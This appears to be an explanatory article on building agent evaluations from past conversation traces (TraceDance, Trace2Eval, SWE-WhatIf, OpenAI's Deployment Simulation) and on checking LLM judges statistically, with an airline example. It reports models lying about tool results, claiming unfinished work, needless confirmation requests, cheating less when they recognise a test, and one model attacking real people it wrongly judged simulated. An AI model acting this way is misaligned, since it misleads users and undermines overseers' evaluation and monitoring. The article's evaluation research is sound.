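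The judges' pass/fail verdicts matched the human ones 81% of the time, as often as the two people matched each other. That rate is easy to reach, because people passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a judge that failed every response would have matched them 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 between the judges and people and 0.31 between the two people. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, though an average over many tests is more reliable.

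The nine models passed 26.7% of the tests on average, ranging from 22.9% for Qwen3.7-Max to 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models were fairly good at producing valid tool calls (67.9%) but very bad at making a necessary check before going ahead (8.1%), which an agent that handles bookings has to do all the time. Newer models may do better.

The models failed 73% of the time on average, but they repeated the old mistake in only about 28% of all responses. Those repeats made up 38.1% of the failures. In another 57.0% of the failures, or about 42% of all responses, the models avoided the mistake but didn't meet the full rubric. The remaining failures were unclear. A developer who wants to know whether a mistake has come back should look at the 28% figure.

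Pass rates also depend on the pass mark. If a mean score of 3 were enough to pass, the rate for necessary checks would rise from 8.1% to 26.8%. Valid tool calls were the easiest of the four groups of behaviour, and necessary checks the hardest, under every pass mark that Min and colleagues tried.

### Why the pass rate isn't a deployment failure rate

Every TraceDance test starts from a situation in which an agent has already failed, so the tests are much harder than ordinary use. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 conversations. In 100 of them, the request is confusing and the agent always fails. In the other 9,900, it fails at random 1% of the time. It fails in 100 + 99 = 199 conversations, or about 2%.

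The airline makes a test from each of the 199 failures and reruns the same agent on them. The agent fails the 100 confusing ones and about one of the others, so it passes about 98 of 199, or 49%, far below its 98% success rate in real use.

It could also lead the developers to think the agent had improved. The agent failed all of these conversations the first time and now passes half of them, although nobody has changed anything, because the random mistakes didn't recur. To find out whether an update helped, the developers have to run the old and new versions on the same tests, preferably several times each, and compare the pass rates.

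This comparison can still mislead, because the tests leave out the conversations that the old agent handled correctly. If an update fixes all 100 confusing requests but makes the agent fail 3% of the ordinary ones, the pass rate on the 199 tests rises from 49% to about 98%, while the number of failures in 10,000 conversations rises from 199 to about 300. The airline can catch this by adding a random sample of conversations to the tests, including decisions of the same kind that the old agent got right. Otherwise, if the tests include only credits issued too early, an agent that never issues credit would pass them all.

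Min and colleagues accept that their pass rates apply to situations where the behaviour has already occurred and don't measure how common it is in deployment. They also checked whether selecting these situations puts models related to the original ones at a disadvantage. Most of the traces came from ByteDance's Doubao Seed models, and one of the nine models tested was a newer Doubao model. Compared with the other eight, it did 0.9 percentage points worse on tests built from its own family's traces than on the rest (confidence interval −2.9 to 1.1). A large disadvantage is therefore unlikely, so the selection shouldn't greatly distort comparisons between models.

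### What one turn can't show

The other main criticism is that an agent may start badly and recover, or start well and then fail. In the installation example, Claude Opus 4.8 might have created a virtual environment on its next turn, after a harmless check, but the test ended before that turn.

This affects agents that plan first more than others. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, while other responses to the same prefixes passed 30.8% of the time. Of the responses that began with a to-do list, 91% included no other tool call. The agent may well make the necessary check a moment later, so these scores probably understate how well such agents behave over a whole run.

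Min and colleagues reply in their paper's limitations section that the method is meant to complement tests in a working environment. Many traces come from private code, internal tools and personal accounts that evaluators can't access, and testing a single turn doesn't require access to them. It also lets every model respond to the same situation. This is a good defence of the method, but testing one turn still doesn't measure recovery.

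The airline would meet this problem in the traveller's case if the prefix ended just before the credit. A new agent might ask what the traveller wants, which is right, or issue the credit, which is wrong. But it might also look up the fare rules, which wouldn't yet show whether it will handle the case correctly. The airline could supply the result of any harmless lookup and let the agent continue until it asks a question, changes the booking or gives a final answer. It would need to have that result in the trace or its own records, but wouldn't need to rebuild anything else.

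### Rebuilding the user's starting point

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It rebuilds the situation in which a user asked a coding agent for something, gives the same request to a new agent, and grades what that agent delivers. The recorded run need not have failed, which avoids the bias from selecting known failures, but the researchers have to make sure that the requests resemble real traffic.

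They began with about 20,000 traces from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code. A language model labelled these on six characteristics, such as the type of task, the technical field and the user's role. A program then chose 300 of them so that each label was about as common as in the full set of code traces. Bug fixes, for example, made up 1,046 of the 14,603 traces, so their target was 21.5 out of 300, and the program chose 22. It picked one trace at a time, always the one whose labels were furthest below their targets.

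Bug fixes made up 13.9% of the requests the program chose, closely matching their 13.8% share of all user requests with a labelled task type. By comparison, they made up 67.4% of a combined set of tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark.

The researchers then cut the 300 traces to 129. A language model voted five times on whether to keep each one, and people decided the close cases. They removed trivial edits, unclear requests, duplicates, and tasks that depended on missing private files or outside services. They tried to preserve the mix of labels, but Shi and colleagues report the close match only for the 300 candidates, not the final 129. The final tasks are also bound to be harder and more self-contained than typical requests, because the researchers deliberately removed trivial tasks and those with missing dependencies.

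A trace seldom includes all the user's files, so language-model agents have to reconstruct them. They restore any text the trace shows to its state before the original agent changed it. They download public data and write plausible replacements for missing parts, without changing the known text.

The order of events in the recording helps establish which software the user had. If the recorded agent used a library without installing it, the library must have been there from the start. If the agent installed the library partway through, the rebuilt environment should start without it.

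### Testing the rebuild

To test the rebuilt environment, Shi and colleagues run the old agent's tool calls again in their original order. For each call *t*, a language model compares the new result with the recorded one and gives a score *m*ₜ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that they are identical. With *n* scored calls,

replay score = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *n*.

If nine of ten calls give identical results and one can't find its file, the replay score is 0.9. The calls with low scores show what needs repair. The system usually gets three attempts, and then a person checks the result.

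The replay scores come from a calibration set of 143 cases, separate from the 129 tasks. Ten cases needed hardware or systems that the researchers couldn't provide, and one assessment was incomplete. The other 132 had a mean replay score of 0.9175, and 119 of them scored at least 0.8. Among the cases scored both before and after repairs, the mean had risen from 0.82. In another check, reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt sets of files (82.6%).

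An average can hide a serious gap. In the example with a score of 0.9, the missing file might be the one the user wanted fixed. Replay also tests only the path the old agent took, so even with a perfect replay score, a new agent may open a file the old one never touched and find it missing or full of invented text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks lack core files even after a person has checked them, so a new agent that fails such a task may have done nothing wrong.

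### A rubric from people's reasons

The rubric in Trace2Eval is based on reasons that people gave for preferring one coding result to another. Of the reasons reviewed, 58.5% involved whether the result did everything requested, 33.8% whether it ran, and 26.2% how it handled errors. Experts used these concerns to define 11 criteria in three weighted groups: accuracy (50%), code quality (35%) and user experience (15%). They set the weights by how much they thought each criterion matters to users, not by how often people had mentioned it.

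A judging agent reads the code, runs the program and scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. It agreed with the final human verdict 93.0% of the time on whether a result was at least partly adequate (a score above 0). Its agreement on exact scores was only slightly better than chance (weighted kappa of 0.173).

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the rubric could help agents improve. Nineteen combinations of a model and an agent program completed the tasks, received feedback based on their scores and revised their work. Their scores rose by an average of 10.05 points on a 100-point scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code improved the most, by 19.28 points.

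The same rubric guided the revision and measured the improvement, so agents told what the grader found lacking should score better with that grader, whether or not a user would prefer the result.

One of the paper's two replies is a control condition in which the agents got a second attempt with only the original request. Their scores rose by about 4.3 points on average, so feedback accounts for the other 5.8 points of the gain with feedback. This doesn't answer the objection, because both conditions were scored with the same rubric.

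The second reply is better. Shi and colleagues examined individual revisions and found improvements that anyone could verify without the rubric. In one case, a user had asked for a login service that other programs could call. The first version didn't compile, but the revision made after feedback compiled and answered login requests correctly.

Even this example partly supports the objection. The score rose from 47 to 98, and the three user-experience criteria supplied about 24 points of that 51-point gain. The agent had added a login page, although the paper describes the request as being for a service, not a page. The user may have liked the page, but the rubric rewarded it without anyone asking whether they did. A fairer test would show users the first and second versions in random order, without scores, and let them choose the one they prefer.

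### Who answers the agent's questions?

Trace2Eval gives the agent a request and grades the final result, but the agent has no user to consult. An airline's agent that asked "refund or later flight?" would get no answer. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restores a project's code to a known version and has a language model play the user, with instructions on which of the recorded user's requests to make and when. If no request fits, the simulated user stays silent and the agent carries on. *SWE-Together* fixes the rubric before any new agent starts.

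Wu and colleagues turned only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions (0.97%) into tasks. They rejected sessions whose main result depended on outside conditions, such as private passwords or the state of a live service. The same rule would exclude almost all of an airline's booking sessions, so the airline would need a test copy of its database.

Kim and colleagues argue that a list of recorded messages is too rigid. Their system, SWE-WhatIf, infers what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. The simulated user then objects to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

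To compare the approaches, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to repeat them. If the simulated user is realistic, the first agent should do better, judged by both its success and how many messages the user had to send. It won 66.3% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf. With the simulated user from SWE-Together, it won 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance. In 96.1% of its replays, the SWE-Together user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in.

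SWE-WhatIf has gaps too. Its simulated user ignores anything the real user showed no feelings about in the recording. SWE-WhatIf also assumes that the real user accepted any result they didn't object to, so if the traveller took the credit and left, the simulated traveller would presumably be happy with a credit.

The airline can handle this by writing two tests, one in which the simulated traveller wants a refund and one in which they only want to know their options. In both, the agent should ask what the traveller wants and then act on the answer. The tests don't reproduce what the real traveller wanted, which nobody knows, but they still check for the agent's mistake.

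### Cut or rebuild?

The systems differ in how much of the past they hold fixed, and this determines what they can grade.

| | TraceDance | Trace2Eval | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The whole conversation up to the decision | The request, files and software at the start | The opening request, the starting environment and the user's aims |
| The new agent provides | One turn | A complete run | A complete run, with replies from a simulated user |
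| What it can grade | One action, reaction or claim | The finished result | The finished result and how many messages it took |
| What it can't show | Whether the agent recovers or succeeds | How it would deal with a user's replies | Reactions for which the recording has no evidence |
| Main cost | Finding and confirming examples | Rebuilding the environment, a full run and three rounds of grading | Rebuilding the environment, a full run and a simulated user |

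Building a TraceDance benchmark took an average of 552 model calls and about 25 million tokens per successful request, or roughly 620,000 tokens per test. After that, each test requires one turn from the new model and a score from each of three judges. Trace2Eval needs several agents and a person to rebuild a single user's environment, and then a full run for every model.

Trace2Eval and TraceDance catch different failures. Trace2Eval grades the finished result, so an agent that exposed a password along the way could still get full marks. TraceDance can test for that mistake, but it can't show whether the finished program works.

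In the traveller's credit case, a cut is enough to test whether the agent asks first. To test whether the agent then refunds the right amount to the right card, the airline has to rebuild the case. This should be easier than rebuilding a programmer's computer, because the airline owns the booking system. It can copy the traveller's booking as it stood that day into a test database and set the date to before Friday's flight. The airline could reasonably make a cut test for every confirmed failure and rebuild only the cases where the later steps matter.

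Cut tests also need maintenance, because the prefix contains the agent's old instructions. Min and colleagues gave every model the recorded instructions unchanged, which is right for comparing models. An airline that wants to test new instructions must put them in the prefix and check that the earlier steps still make sense under them. If the new policy requires the agent to issue a credit whenever a relative is in hospital, the old test would fail an agent that followed it.

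## How well do past conversations predict the behaviour of a new version?

Tests made from confirmed failures, such as those TraceDance builds, show whether a new version of an agent repeats known mistakes, but not how many of next month's travellers it will let down or whether it will fail in new ways. To estimate that before release, the airline needs a random sample of ordinary conversations and some reason to believe that next month's will resemble them.

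OpenAI has tried this on a large scale with Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to forecast how often new models in ChatGPT would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

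1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each of these prefixes.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, write instructions for an LLM judge on each kind, and then freeze the instructions. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
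5. After release, the researchers run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Unlike TraceDance's prefixes, most of these come from conversations where nothing went wrong, so the results can be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. If the airline regenerated 20,000 replies and the judge found 60 that changed a booking without the traveller's agreement, the forecast would be 300 such failures per 100,000 replies.

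As in any comparison between versions, the judges have to stay the same, but they don't have to be right. A judge that misses half of the unauthorised changes before the release will probably miss about half of them afterwards too. The fifth step therefore tests the sample and the simulation, but not the judge.

### Will a problem get better or worse?

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

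The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or conversations, such as harassment. The other nine included lying about what a tool had returned, claiming to have finished an unfinished task, and "confirmation hacking", where the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing what the user wants.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after OpenAI had released those models. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are a stricter but imperfect test. The researchers registered a first set before the release, improved the simulation after it, and registered a revised set in April before looking at the outcomes.

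The evaluation compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already uses before releases, on nine kinds of harmful content. The hard prompts come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Over three releases, the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

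The gap is partly due to extremist content, which accounted for three of the hard prompts' six errors. No model had failed any of the prompts in that category, so the hard prompts predicted no change each time. In the other ten cases, Deployment Simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. This is still a weakness of the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show that behaviour is getting worse.

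Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, predictions from Deployment Simulation were right in 20 and predictions from the hard prompts were right in 16.

### How often will it happen?

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might therefore be forecast to occur 15 or 6.7 times.

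A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. That forecast takes no extra work, so a simulation should be more accurate. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
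| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. Its worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this problem would be nearly solved, but it tripled, to about 21 times the predicted rate.

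To compare the two sets of forecasts overall, Williams and colleagues used a score that depends on how surprising each forecast makes the outcome. If *p* is the forecast rate and θ the observed one, the loss per reply is

loss = −[θ ln *p* + (1 − θ) ln(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* = θ. Deployment Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher. The study therefore found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates (*p* = 0.66).

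That average depends mostly on a few common behaviours. The large success on lying about tools and the large failure on fabricated facts nearly cancel out, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have performed almost equally well. Deployment Simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 cases where the rate changed less, since assuming no change is already nearly accurate when little changes.

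In 6 of 9 cases, Deployment Simulation had a lower loss than the rates estimated from the hard prompts (*p* = 0.047). The original count was 8 of 9, but the researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated the hard-prompt rates. Because they corrected it after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the result as confirmation.

### Unfaithful environments and changed traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the environment in which the model works, or because users send different messages after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. These prefixes contain the messages users actually sent to GPT-5.4, so apart from chance, any remaining error must come from the simulated environment.

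Let *F* be the original forecast, *S* the rate in this second simulation and *R* the real rate. Then

*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*).

The ratio *F*/*S* measures the effect of using older conversations, and *S*/*R* measures the effect of the environment. For example, if *R* is 30 per 100,000, *S* is 10 and *F* is 20, the environment cuts the rate to a third and the older conversations double it. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.5.

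The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from that which serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, because developers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 took place within about three and a half months of each other, in the same product. The study doesn't show how well the method would work after a bigger change in traffic.

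Misbehaviour rates also varied while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think that the most recent traffic may be better. An airline would also have to consider the season, because a quiet October contains few of the conversations that snowstorms cause in January.

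The airline can partly correct for a faulty environment by also simulating the old version and comparing the two rates. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulated rates were too low for both models, but they still showed a clear rise.

### Simulating the tools

A faithful environment is hardest to provide for coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one run. Letting an unreleased agent use the live tools instead is risky. An airline's agent, for example, might issue real refunds that it shouldn't.

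Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the tools. It reads each call and writes the result that the tool would probably have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could return the recorded result for an identical call and reproduce failures such as an unavailable service;
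- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

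However, a tool result can look real and be wrong. "Refund issued" and "ticket not eligible" are equally convincing replies from a refund tool, but only one of them is what the airline's system would have returned. As a more direct check on the forecasts, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. They also made forecasts for its successor, GPT-5.5, but did not report how these compared with its behaviour after release.

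If the airline had a test copy of its booking system, it would need a language model only to imitate services it doesn't control, such as the insurer's.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

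Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors in these forecasts were about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, as for other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Conversations this short give a model few opportunities to misreport what it has done.

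WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they date from well before that model existed. Old conversations can therefore expose a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it. An airline that hasn't launched its agent yet would probably do better with its own emails and call transcripts, where travellers ask about flights, than with public chats.

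### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Another advantage of real conversations over invented tests is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

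| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Two groups of alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% and 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% and 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% and 76.0% |

The copy also classified at least 98.9% of ordinary mathematics and programming tests as tests. It seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

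Evidence points in both directions on whether models behave better when they recognise a test, so evaluators can't assume that test results are a best case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

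*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern, with six models doing worse in agent safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, since a sentence about measuring agent behaviour comes close to stating the objective.

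Evaluators therefore can't correct their results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

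Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably identify the affected runs. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%.

The institute's more recent tests suggest that this kind of oversight is becoming harder because several of the properties that let developers monitor AI systems are weakening (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

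This matters for Deployment Simulation too, because its judges read the model's reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. For example, a reply counts as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a new model simply stopped writing down its doubts, its forecast rate of fabricated facts would fall. The check after release would confirm that forecast, even though users would still receive the same false statements.

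A model may conclude that it is in a simulation even when the setting is real. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. An airline's evaluators shouldn't dismiss an unauthorised refund in a test just because the agent's reasoning called the traveller fictional, since the agent might reason the same way about a real traveller.

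### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A simulation can find only the failures that occur in its sample. If a failure has probability *p* in each reply and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at the usual 95% level, we set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

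If 100,000 replies contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per 100,000. An airline whose agent sends two million replies a year could still have up to 60 failures in that time.

Failure rates estimated from small counts are also imprecise. If the airline finds 5 failures in 100,000 replies, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.6 to 11.7 per 100,000, so a new version with 8 failures in the same number of replies isn't clearly worse than an old one with 5.

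Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of this reasoning to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. A kind with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The audit found no new kinds, so under that assumption there were probably none at or above this rate.

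There is little evidence that past conversations predict how a new version will behave. The researchers found calculator hacking when they ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, and they conclude that the audit would have caught it before release. But this is a single success, and they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common.

Random sampling is impractical for much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and the airline would need to sample 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for rare but serious harm.

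Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of the airline's conversations mention a hospital, and a sample of 10,000 of these contains 50 wrong refunds. That is a rate of 0.5%, so hospital conversations contribute 0.01 × 0.005, or 5 wrong refunds per 100,000 conversations overall. A plain random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain none or one of these refunds. But this method works only if the airline has guessed correctly where the failures are, and it provides no data on the other 99% of conversations.

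### What the logs leave out

Past conversations leave out requests that users didn't make because the old agent couldn't handle them. If the airline's new agent can rebook a whole family at once, travellers will start asking it to. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of the old kinds of request and 2% of family rebookings, which grow to a tenth of all requests. The forecast from old logs would be 0.1%, but the real failure rate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, nearly three times as high. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method still works when a model's abilities jump like this. The airline would have to write its own tests for family rebookings before the release.

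The logs also underrepresent people who gave up on the old agent. If it handled illness badly, some travellers with a sick relative will have started phoning instead. The sample then contains fewer of the conversations that most need testing, and these travellers may come back if the new version is better. The airline can look for them in its call records.

Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, its Enterprise version and employees' conversations, along with traffic from Codex and from other companies' software. Apart from the separate experiment on tool simulation, the study therefore excludes much of the work that agents do. It may also underrepresent sensitive conversations if people choose Temporary Chats for them.

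For technical reasons, the researchers also excluded conversations with attached files. If the airline did the same, its sample would omit every traveller who attached a hospital letter. If its privacy rules allow, the airline could check how much this matters by comparing the share of included and excluded conversations that led to a complaint or a reversed decision.

Removing identifying information to protect privacy can change the test. Williams and colleagues removed it before they used the conversations. If the airline deleted a traveller's booking number, the new agent couldn't look up the booking and would have to ask for the number, which the real agent wouldn't have done. The airline should instead replace the number with that of an invented booking on the same terms.

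Finally, the logs don't contain the replies users would have given to a different answer, so the simulation stops at the new version's first reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. But their main study counted misbehaviour in single chat replies, so that result may not hold for an agent whose mistakes come several turns later. In a separate post on long-running agents, OpenAI advises matching evaluations to the length and mix of real runs.

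Only real travellers can supply the missing replies. The airline could give the new version to 1% of them at first and have a clerk approve every change to a booking. If the airline has 10,000 conversations a month, the new version would handle about 100 of them. Even if none of those went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

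## How can one tell whether the grader is right?

An airline with 10,000 conversations a month can't have people read them all, so an LLM judge has to grade most of the traces. The judge makes mistakes, which affect every pass rate and every comparison between versions of the agent. To measure these mistakes, the airline needs people to grade some of the same traces.

### Comparing the judge with people

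Take the criterion "the agent got the traveller's agreement before changing the booking". The airline can check the judge in four steps.

1. It draws traces at random from recent traffic.
2. People who know the policy grade each trace without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. The airline sets some of the graded traces aside and uses the rest to write and adjust the judge's instructions.
4. It runs the finished judge on the held-out traces and compares its verdicts with the human ones.

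The held-out traces are necessary because instructions adjusted until they match 50 human verdicts may work only on those 50. If developers change the instructions again after seeing the held-out results, they need new held-out traces.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe software for building and testing such judges. They tried it on chemistry exam answers that people had marked criterion by criterion. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict in 78.0% of 819 held-out decisions, and in 80.7% when its instructions included five graded examples. Adding the examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong.

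Each criterion needs its own check. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the same model labelled response length correctly 81% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the overlong answers, compared with 70% of those that were too short.

### Why 90% agreement can mean little

Suppose a person and the judge each pass 90 of 100 runs, and they agree on 90.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
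| Person passes | 85 | 5 |
| Person fails | 5 | 5 |

The judge agreed with the person 90% of the time but missed half of the bad runs. A program that passed every run without reading it would have the same rate of agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Two graders who each passed 90% of runs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, while the program that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

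Kappa also depends on the share of runs that are good. A judge that passes 95% of good runs and fails 70% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.65 if half the runs are good, but only 0.32 if 98% are good. An airline that improved its agent might therefore see kappa fall and wrongly conclude that its judge had got worse.

It's better to report separately the share of good runs that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and the share of bad runs that it fails (its specificity). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the two. The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 72%, while the program that passes everything gets 50%.

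The 50% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 10 bad runs. The true specificity could easily be anywhere between 20% and 80%, so a useful check needs many more bad runs than a random sample of 100 usually contains.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 90% agreement can report a pass rate up to 10 points too high or too low, and that the error can differ from one model to another. Without further information, the airline could be sure which of two versions was better only if their true pass rates differed by more than 20 points.

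### Correcting the pass rate

If the airline knows the judge's sensitivity *q*₁ and specificity *q*₀, it can work back from the reported pass rate *p* to the true one, θ. The judge passes most of the good runs and wrongly passes some of the bad ones:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good runs, fails 70% of bad ones and passes 80% of all runs. The estimated share of runs that are good is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%.

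Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and researchers have used it for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. They point out that the raw score can be too high or too low. The judge in the example overstates pass rates below about 86% and understates higher ones, so it would report about 94% for an agent that is right 99% of the time. A real gain of 10 points raises its reported rate by only 6.5 points.

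Lee and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the airline measured those error rates on 100 good and 100 bad runs and the judge then graded 1,000 new runs, the interval for the true rate would be about 70% to 85%. If the judge graded a million new runs instead, the interval would narrow only to 71% to 84%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

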